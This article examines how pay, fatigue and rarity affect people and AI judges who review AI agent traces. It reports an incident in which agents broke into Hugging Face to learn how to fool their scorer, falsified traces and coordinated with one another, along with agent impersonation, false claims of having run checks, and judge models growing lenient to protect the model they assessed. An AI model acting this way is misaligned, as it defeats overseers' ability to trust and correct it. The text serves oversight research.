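# Incentives for people and automated systems that judge AI agent behaviour

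## What evaluators of AI agents do and how their incentives can fail

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, searching files, calling other programs and sometimes writing to other agents. The software around it records each run in a trace, which contains the agent's actions, tool calls, outputs and any visible reasoning. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a guide for developers, describes giving traces "structured scores or labels" for correctness, quality or adherence to expectations. Both people and other AI models do this grading. Their decisions influence which agents a developer releases, what behaviour it tries to train out of them and what the public hears after an accident. Pay, penalties and reputation can change how closely someone reads a trace and how frankly they report what is in it.

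In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside account of their behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had access to about 1,300 traces and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

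They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and cared less about stealing the answers. The agents recognised that the attack fell outside their task and joined anyway. About 7% of the traces contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small trials of this. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, added that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

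Three people could not have reached these conclusions by reading alone, because many of the traces ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR acknowledges that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data and that another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one trace, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private repository under an innocuous description, but the analysis agent's write-up did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent reviewed the write-up and said it was perhaps too severe, because other agents had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice for this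 work because copies of it made up about 5% of the attackers.

### Verdicts and the ways they go wrong

Most evaluators, human or automated, give a verdict, which is much shorter than METR's report. A verdict is either a pass or flag decision or a probability that the trace contains misbehaviour. Passing a bad trace is a miss, and flagging a good one is a false alarm.

How often a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of traces that contain misbehaviour or error. Suppose 10 traces in 1,000 are bad, and a human reviewer catches 8 of them but also flags a tenth of the 990 good ones. Of the reviewer's 107 flags, 99 are false alarms. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to its human auditors' error rates and finds that at a base rate of 1%, only about 1.6% of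 flags would be correct. Much of the trouble with incentives arises because a reviewer who passes all 1,000 traces without opening any is still right 990 times.

### Who gives the verdicts

Paid annotators work for a wage or a fee per item, often through a vendor, and may never meet the people who use their labels. Volunteers do similar work without pay, such as voting on a public website for the better of two chatbot answers. Their reasons include curiosity and standing among other volunteers.

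Users also act as evaluators when an agent asks for permission. They want the job finished, and each request delays it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents.

An assessor is an outside organisation, such as METR, that examines a developer's models or agents and reports on them, usually on terms it had to negotiate with that developer. An automated judge is an AI model that gives verdicts on the output or behaviour of an AI system. Automated judges also form part of the other arrangements. METR's analysis agents did much of its reading as an assessor, and Anthropic has replaced most of those permission prompts with an automated check.

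### Lazy verdicts and biased verdicts

A verdict is lazy when the evaluator has put in too little effort to know whether it is right. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls one form of this "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after many requests. The 97% figure does not prove this by itself, because most of the commands were probably harmless and Anthropic was making a case for a product that removes the prompts. Better evidence comes from the company's study of paid testers, who stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. People who could not recognise a dangerous command would have done equally badly throughout.

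A verdict is biased when an interest distorts the evaluator's effort or reporting. The reviewer may find a problem and leave it out, or may see where a problem is likely to be and not look there. This can happen without a bribe or a fee. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. But its work depends on good relations with developers, and it disclosed in a footnote that its investigators were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. This concern affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and an assessor that discloses such a pressure is easier to trust than one that keeps quiet about it.

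The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shorter queues, more time or better pay may cure laziness, but they do little for a reviewer who has read the trace and doesn't want to report what is in it. The two problems can look alike from outside, since tired and compromised reviewers both tend to pass the work. For example, the charitable summaries written by METR's analysis agents might reflect shallow reading or some learned sympathy for other agents, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception.

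### Why the payer cannot simply buy effort

Economists use the term moral hazard for the problem that arises when the payer cannot see how much effort a worker puts in. Suppose a reviewer earns a flat fee of $30 per trace. Reading the trace properly takes an hour, which the reviewer values at $25, while skimming it takes time worth $2. The reviewer comes out $5 ahead by reading carefully and $28 ahead by skimming, and can submit the same verdict, "pass", either way. Professional pride or fear of losing the contract may still lead the reviewer to read carefully, but the flat fee provides no incentive to do so.

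Paying reviewers for correct verdicts gives them little reason to read carefully when bad traces are rare. Suppose again that one trace in a hundred is bad. A reviewer who passes everything unread is right 99% of the time, while one who reads carefully, catches nine bad traces in ten and never raises a false alarm is right 99.9% of the time. Careful reading therefore raises the chance of earning a bonus by 0.9 percentage points and costs an extra $23 of effort, so the bonus would have to exceed $2,500 per trace to make it worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general result of this kind: when people label data with an AI's help, paying them for accuracy stops inducing effort as the AI becomes more accurate.

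Such a bonus also assumes that somebody knows the correct verdict when it is due, and often nobody does. A false alarm tends to come to light because a flag prompts someone to take a second look. A miss is left among the passed traces, where it may go unnoticed until the agent does visible damage, or may never be found. The payer could have a second person read everything again, but that costs as much as the first reading and raises the same doubt about effort.

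A second reading of a trace would not always settle how to label it. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that occasionally returned wrong results. In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continued with 6 without rerunning the calculation or mentioning the difference. It was harder to judge whether the agent had checked the tool's work than whether its final answer was right. Two annotators who had not seen any earlier labels answered the harder kind of question for 40 randomly chosen traces. Their agreement was 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

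METR ran into the same problem on a larger scale. The share of agents with a clear interest in tampering with their traces was 20% or more under a narrow criterion and about 50% under looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of tampering. A payer who wants to reward "correct" verdicts on such a question has to choose a definition first, and reviewers will then learn it.

### Paying for honest probabilities

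Where the truth eventually comes out, a payer can at least remove the reward for overstating or understating confidence by using a proper scoring rule. This is a payment formula that gives reviewers the best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The reviewer states a probability *p* that the trace is bad. The loss is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the trace proves bad and 0 if it proves good, so lower is better.

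A reviewer who is 90% sure that a trace is bad, and says 90%, expects a loss of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², which is 0.09. Saying 100% instead gives 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1², or 0.10. Exaggeration costs a little. In general, a reviewer whose real belief is *q* expects to lose

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on the reviewer's forecast, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. If the loss were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the same reviewer would expect to lose 0.18 by saying 90% and 0.10 by saying 100%, so the formula would reward reviewers for overstating their confidence.

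A proper scoring rule rewards reviewers for reporting what they believe, but it can give them little reason to investigate. Suppose the payer offers $10 per trace, less $10 times the loss. If 1% of traces are bad, a reviewer who opens none of them and writes "1%" every time expects a loss of 0.0099 per trace, so perfect knowledge would add only about ten cents per trace to the fee. Outside interests can also outweigh the reward for honesty. A reviewer who is 90% sure that a trace is bad but reports 10% gives up $6.40 in expected pay, and a friendly relationship with the agent's developer could easily be worth more than that.

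Few experiments vary the incentives for reading agent traces, so how far real reviewers respond to such schemes is largely unknown. Shenoy and colleagues, for example, offered their auditors no bonus for detection and did not compare incentives. The evidence on pay comes mostly from related tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not change human raters' overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, although it seemed to help on the harder items.

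### What counts as an incentive for an automated judge

An automated judge isn't paid, but two things can act as incentives for it. The first is the reward it was trained on. Developers train a model to produce outputs that score well under some formula, and that formula shapes how the model behaves later. If the score rises whenever the judge agrees with human labels, training also rewards it for repeating the labellers' mistakes. If a guess scores as well as a checked answer, training doesn't encourage the model to check.

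The second is what the prompt says about consequences. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed financial figures drafted by another model. The reviewing model could look up one line of a company's statement at a time, and its prompt put a price on checking and on missed errors. Each doubling of the error rate stated in the prompt added about one and a half lookups. Reviews with a single lookup caught 32% of defective drafts, while reviews with nine, enough to cover every line, caught all of them. In a related experiment, every review that looked up a line exposing a wrong figure corrected it, so the misses came from not looking. This was laziness, and the wording of the prompt could reduce it.

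Prompts can also change verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models assess the same 1,520 responses and changed only a short sentence about the consequences of the verdicts. When told that low scores would get the assessed model retrained or decommissioned, the judges became more lenient. In the worst case, their detection of unsafe content fell by 30% in relative terms.

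## How much effort it takes to review an agent trace

Even a reviewer with good reason to be careful has to find the few entries that matter in a long trace, and these are often far from where the problem becomes visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared after another two-thirds of it. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only the end of that trace would see that the message was unanswered but not why.

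In 72% of the failed runs, the trace contained evidence of the error before the failure, so a thorough reader had a chance of catching it. In the rest, a reader would have needed outside knowledge or a new check to catch it. These figures are rough, because an AI model did the annotation and the team excluded traces longer than 200,000 characters as too long to read in one pass.

### Checking a computer-use agent

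*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that operates a web browser and shows the user its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct figure. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted it anyway.

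In the next study, participants judged finished answers with three kinds of hand-prepared summary. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is loose because each design came with different tasks. The checklist also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a sensible plan easy to see but can hide a badly executed step.

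The final study compared a new interface, which linked the checklist to the full trace, with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. Accuracy hardly differed, with 37 of 48 verdicts correct (77%) using the new interface and 35 of 48 (73%) using the ordinary one.

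The new interface did not help participants catch more errors. The study's averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the small difference in accuracy arose because they rejected two more good answers with the old one. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 with the old interface to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale. All of this is uncertain because the study had only twelve participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain.

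The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met appeared with a green tick. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

### Plenty of checks, but the wrong ones

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied these misdirected checks more closely in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

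In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required tests, but in 23 of those the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task called for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this error. Someone who thought to enter a charge and an equal refund could easily find it, because the total should then be zero.

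Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants "never produced the one piece of evidence" that would have exposed a defect, which is true of 34 of the 43 failures. In the other nine, participants produced the evidence but misread it in five cases, and recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it in four. Participants' confidence gave little warning of failure, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures.

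Skill seems to have mattered. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing a defect already found, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have led participants to fix more defects.

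Between the two rounds of the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks as often as before, but aimed them better and read the results more accurately. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant began to think "there might be a trap in the questions". The alertness that followed a visible failure seems to have faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though those 11 cases involved only six people.

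### Tired reviewers and approval prompts

Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time sees a long run of correct tasks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this work weakens the abilities it requires. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own job, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than they can read them. Over months, people who delegate a task also lose practice in judging it. Attention can fall within a single session, as it did among Anthropic's paid testers.

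If attention runs out, asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with an automated guard that scores each action for risk, allows the low-scoring ones and refers the rest to a person. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at the *n*th referral is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of referrals the reviewer can handle before tiring. With *C* at 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th referral, 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

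Suppose that 125 actions arrive and only the last is dangerous. If the guard refers them all to the reviewer, the reviewer has a 20% chance of catching the dangerous one. If the guard instead allows the 80 actions that look safest, there is a 10% risk that the dangerous one is among them. Otherwise, it reaches the reviewer 45th and has a 60% chance of being caught, so the overall chance of catching it is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Referring too few actions is also dangerous because the guard itself then allows more bad ones, so the safest number to refer is somewhere in between.

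| Referrals before tiring (*C*) | Safest referral rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewer took part. The reported agreement on which actions were risky, a kappa of 0.52, was between three AI personas standing in for people. The risk scores came from a real AI model, which rated 125 deliberately difficult actions that Turan had labelled alone. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and the peak follows from it. The peak also requires a guard that can tell risky actions from safe ones better than chance. If the guard chose at random, every extra referral would still add at least a one-in-five chance of catching a risky action, so referring everything would be best.

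The 64% and 72% figures are not recommended settings, because the model assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The model is more useful for showing that a harmless request can reduce safety, because reviewing it uses attention that the reviewer will need for a later, dangerous one.

### Why rare misbehaviour is easy to miss

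A rested reviewer can still miss something because it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In the original experiment, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did (summarised in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

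The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before reporting something they don't expect to see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from other items, but it raised their threshold for reporting a target by about 1.8 standard deviations. The true increase is probably smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest effects. Professionals and novices did not differ measurably.

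Raising the threshold is a sensible response for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, that person should flag a trace only if the evidence in it is more than

(1 − *b*)/*b*

times as likely to come from a bad trace as from a good one, where *b* is the base rate. The ratio is 1 when half the traces are bad and 99 when 1% are. Take a reviewer who gets 84% of both good and bad traces right in an evenly mixed queue. If the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of trace, the same reviewer would maximise accuracy at a 1% base rate by missing about 90% of the bad ones. Only if a miss cost 99 times as much as a false alarm would the threshold return to where it was. Any extra work that a flag creates for the reviewer pushes it the other way.

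Attention may also account for much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses. The study relied on self-reports and a statistical model because the researchers could not assign people to daydream, but it suggests that some misses are lapses of attention rather than considered decisions.

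Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. If each of three people is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

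*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Voting cancels out random mistakes, but it reinforces an error that most of the voters share.

These experiments used images that people judge in seconds, so the size of the effect may not carry over to traces that take an hour to read. The effect may also be weaker for trace reviewers because immediate feedback strengthens it and they seldom get any. But it still appeared in the cell experiment, where students knew that cancerous cells were rare but got no feedback during the main task. A trace reviewer who has passed a hundred harmless runs similarly expects bad ones to be rare, and an agent's plausible explanation of an odd step makes it easy to pass another run. Planted cases are one way to make bad traces seem less rare.

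### A verdict in one step

Reviewers can also form expectations from labels shown on the screen. In an October 2026 audit of automatic trace detectors by Adeniji and colleagues, one author reviewed 90 traces from agents using an unreliable calculator. The questions included whether the final answer was correct and whether the agent had checked the calculator's output. The reviewer could see the detectors' labels and, for 67 traces, confirmed them all in one step instead of answering each question separately.

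The reviewer and the detector agreed on whether the final answer was correct in all 67 traces that could be compared, and each agreement was a one-step confirmation. They were probably right, because the two annotators who worked without seeing the labels also agreed with the detector about correctness in every trace they read. The reviewer also accepted the detector's label for whether the agent had checked the calculator in 67 of 81 traces, but the annotators' agreement with the detector on this label was weak. Cohen's kappa was only 0.28 for one annotator and −0.18 for the other, which is worse than chance.

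Adeniji and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure favoured agreement. The reviewer may have read all 67 traces closely before confirming the labels, but a one-step confirmation would look the same if the reviewer had only glanced at them.

### What more motivation could change

Incentives have some effect on searches for rare targets. Kunar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which paying people for correct responses and penalising misses reduced the prevalence effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them faster and more accurately, but rarity still influenced the search more than reward did.

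Kunar and colleagues also tested ways to motivate people without money, using groups of 20 people with no medical training who searched mammograms for cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses without adding false alarms. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference, though it had helped in a simple letter search. Falsely telling people that they were missing about 40% of cancers reduced misses but increased false alarms, which suggests that they became more willing to report a cancer but no better at recognising one. People told that they were doing well reported the most motivation but missed as many cancers as people told nothing.

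More motivation could plausibly help when the reviewer already knows what to do. For example, the participant who noticed the unofficial website could have opened the official one. In the programming study, one person admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes", and a bonus might have changed that. A bonus might also help reviewers stay attentive, or get them to open a trace before confirming its labels. Penalties for misses could make reviewers flag more readily, but this would also produce more false alarms.

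Tired reviewers need fewer requests and shorter sessions, because paying them more for the three-hundredth approval doesn't make them less tired. If nothing in the trace contradicts the error, or a checklist repeats the agent's own claims, the reviewer needs independent evidence, such as the original web page or a new test. Motivation helps least when reviewers lack skill. Most of the programmers who never thought to test a refund had done some checking and were confident in the result, so a bonus for careful work might only have led them to do more of the same checks.

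## What happens when reviewers are not paid

Volunteers who vote on chatbot answers and users who check an agent's work are not paid to judge. Most of the evidence on how well unpaid people judge comes from the chatbot votes, a student quiz, charity collections, a search for planets and scientific peer review, so it applies only indirectly to agent traces.

### How unpaid review can go wrong

Unpaid reviewers get no compensation for the extra time and effort that careful work takes. Suppose 100 volunteers each spend three hours a week on traces. Fifty read carefully, taking an hour per trace, and the other fifty skim, taking two minutes. The careful readers produce 150 verdicts a week and the skimmers 4,500, so only about 3% of the verdicts come from careful reading, even though half the volunteers are careful. If half of the careful readers then give up, because the work takes them more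 effort or because the skimmers outvote them, the share falls to 1.6%.

Low turnout also gives more weight to people with a stake in the result. Suppose 1,000 people could vote on a model and 20 of them work for its developer. The employees cast 2% of the votes if everyone votes, but 29% if they all vote and only 5% of the others do. Andrew Hall, who studies online democracy at Stanford Graduate School of Business, says low participation followed by "capture by extremists" is very common in online governance. He suggests rewarding people for taking part, and points to Optimism, a blockchain project that gives voters digital tokens.

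Volunteers can also choose what to read, so a long, uneventful trace may get no reader at all, even though it could contain the one bad step that matters. Those who do read it may become less careful as they go, like the users who tire of approval prompts.

### Why volunteers might do better

Volunteers have no quota, and unlike reviewers paid per trace, they don't earn more by reading faster. They can stop when they get bored, so they may give full attention to the traces they do read. They often know the subject or care about the result, and they can't lose a contract for flagging too much. Users who judge an agent's work on their own project also know what they asked for, while a hired reviewer has to guess.

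Money can displace these motives. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI's help. They warn that pay can replace the stakes of the decision as a participant's main reason for making an effort. If a payment of a few cents drives out curiosity or pride, the work gets worse.

### Careless votes on chatbots

Much of the evidence about unpaid verdicts on AI comes from Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project and was long called Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The votes feed a public leaderboard that developers and journalists cite widely.

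The site turns votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score *s*. The chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

1/(1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))),

so two models with equal scores each win half the time.

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated how careless voters could change such a ranking. They took 55,000 real votes on 64 models, treated them all as sincere, replaced a fixed share with random labels and recalculated the ranking. When 10% of the votes were random, the three models they followed diverged: Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

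Zhao and colleagues assumed the 10% figure. They could not estimate how many real votes were careless, and the original 55,000 presumably included some. The simulation also used only a small part of the platform's data, which exceeded two million votes by October 2024. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the 55,000 comparisons, so a few hundred altered votes could affect their results considerably.

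Random votes mostly add noise. If a model truly wins a share *p* of its comparisons and a share *r* of the votes is random, it will on average appear to win

(1 − *r*)*p* + *r*/2.

With *r* at 10%, a true win rate of 60% appears as 59%. Every model's win rate moves towards one half, which narrows the gaps between models without favouring any of them. This fits the erratic results for Llama-2-13b-chat, which fell two places when 5% of the votes were random and rose five when 10% were. More votes would reduce this kind of error.

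Careless verdicts on agent traces are probably worse than random errors, because they are likely to be "pass", the easy verdict. If careful reviewers catch 80% of bad traces, but a tenth of all verdicts are passes given without reading the trace, the detection rate drops to 72%. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind will not raise it. Many traces will also have only one reviewer, so nobody can outvote a careless one.

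### Votes from people with a stake

Voters who want a particular model to win do more damage than careless ones. If they cast 10% of the votes in that model's comparisons, all in its favour, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 64%, and collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't correct the error. In a second simulation by Zhao and colleagues, partisan votes lifted Mistral-7b-instruct from 36th place to 29th. The researchers also sent 100 automated queries to the live site in October 2024 and got past its bot checks, but voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

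*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (ICML 2025) estimated from an offline simulation that about a thousand votes could shift a ranking. That is roughly 0.05% of the two million votes the platform had collected by late 2024. The estimate applies to a site without defences such as those the researchers worked out with the platform's developers.

Developers have a stake in the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that manipulation could be easier because the platform told developers when testing of their models began and which aliases the models would have. The paper did not investigate whether anyone had taken advantage of this.

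Organisers can't simply discard the votes of people who disagree with the majority. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates, all motivated and with no time limit, to rate answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve the education system. Across five aspects of quality and four pairs of models, their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. When conscientious people disagree this much, their votes look much like random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, since people who differ over single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This works only for users who have cast enough votes to produce a ranking.

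### What Arena has changed

Arena has since tightened its rules, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, saying it aimed to exclude people who voted arbitrarily. It did not announce how many votes this removed, so the share of careless votes remains unknown. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently, including one for conversations in which a model's replies reveal its identity, and the rankings barely changed. In March it limited voting on videos to the person who wrote the prompt, whereas other members of its Discord chat community could previously vote too.

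From March 2026, Arena turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, so it collected votes from people who had not come to compare models. Their conversations were longer than those of people who had volunteered to compare models, and their prompts were harder and more often involved coding. The leaderboard had been based on an easier mix of work than many Arena users bring. The new voters also tended to favour the answer on the left, as one would expect if some of them voted without reading both. Arena now corrects for this bias statistically and ignores comparisons that users skip.

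Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, according to the policy Arena published in April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about three percentage points. Arena marks scores from a model's anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. It also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the results.

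Arena's *FAQ* invites visitors to cast as many votes as they like, though only votes on unnamed models count towards the ranking. An earlier analysis by the platform, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, found that one visitor voted 118 times in a single session.

Arena does not seem to pay its voters. Sacra's *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs*, a profile of the company, reports that five million people vote for free, while AI developers pay for evaluations based on their votes. In return, voters can use the models for free. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Some volunteers may feel less generous when they learn of the valuation, but nobody appears to have measured the effect.

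Meshy, a smaller site that generates 3D models, does reward its voters. It offers paying customers up to 200 credits for completing a daily round of comparisons. Because the credits are for finishing the round, customers can earn them fastest by clicking at random.

### From chatbot votes to agents

Arena's users now judge agents as well. In one week they gave its agents 160,480 tasks, many in coding and research. Arena ranks the models partly by whether users press the approve or disapprove button and whether they praise the work, complain about it or accept a correction. These users have a stake in the result because it is their own work, and they can judge whether it is what they wanted.

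Users are less able to judge how the agent behaved. About a third of recent sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of text in the final turn, far more than most people would read. A user whose agent falsely claims to have run a check may well press "approve", and the deception then counts as a success in the ranking. Since October 2026, Arena has therefore published a separate index of misbehaviour, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena defines the failures it covers as acting beyond the user's request or permissions, attributing to users things that the evidence contradicts, and claiming that unfinished work is complete.

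### When a small payment makes things worse

The best-known evidence that paying a little can be worse than paying nothing comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a quiz of 50 questions, chosen to depend more on effort than on knowledge. Each student received 60 shekels (about $17) for attending. One group got nothing more, and the other three got an extra 0.1 shekels (about three US cents), 1 shekel or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

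| Bonus per correct answer | Average correct, out of 50 | Students with fewer than 16 correct, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

A second experiment followed pairs of teenagers who collected money for charity from door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, those promised 1% of their takings collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219. There were 30 pairs in each group.

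Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that any offer of money changes how people see the task. People who would otherwise work out of interest or goodwill compare the pay with the effort, and three cents is a poor reward for a hard question. They may also take the offer as a sign that the task is dull.

The evidence that small payments do harm is weaker than its fame suggests. If the small payment had made no difference, gaps this large would still have arisen by chance about 9% of the time in the quiz and 10% in the charity collection. Much of the fall came from people who hardly tried. Students with at least 16 correct answers averaged 33.1 with no bonus and 30.7 with the smallest one, a difference that could easily be chance. Three unpaid pairs of collectors brought in nothing, compared with nine pairs promised 1%. The most successful collectors seem to have been affected too, since the ten best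 unpaid pairs averaged 439 shekels and the ten best pairs promised 1% averaged 316.

The quiz is also an imperfect model of volunteering, because even the group with no bonus had been paid to attend. It compares a flat fee with a flat fee plus a bonus, and its results suggest that adding a token bonus to reviewers' existing pay may backfire.

Organisers are likely to make this mistake. In the same study, 53 other students earned money based on a quiz-taker's score and chose whether to pay the quiz-taker the 0.1 shekel out of those earnings. Forty-six chose to pay.

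Differences between people may matter as much as differences in pay. A reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News compared the median student in each group and found that the largest gap, between the 0.1-shekel and 1-shekel groups, was 13 correct answers. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles within the 1-shekel group was just as large. An organiser may therefore gain as much from choosing careful reviewers as from adjusting the bonus.

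### Paid crowds and paid peer reviewers

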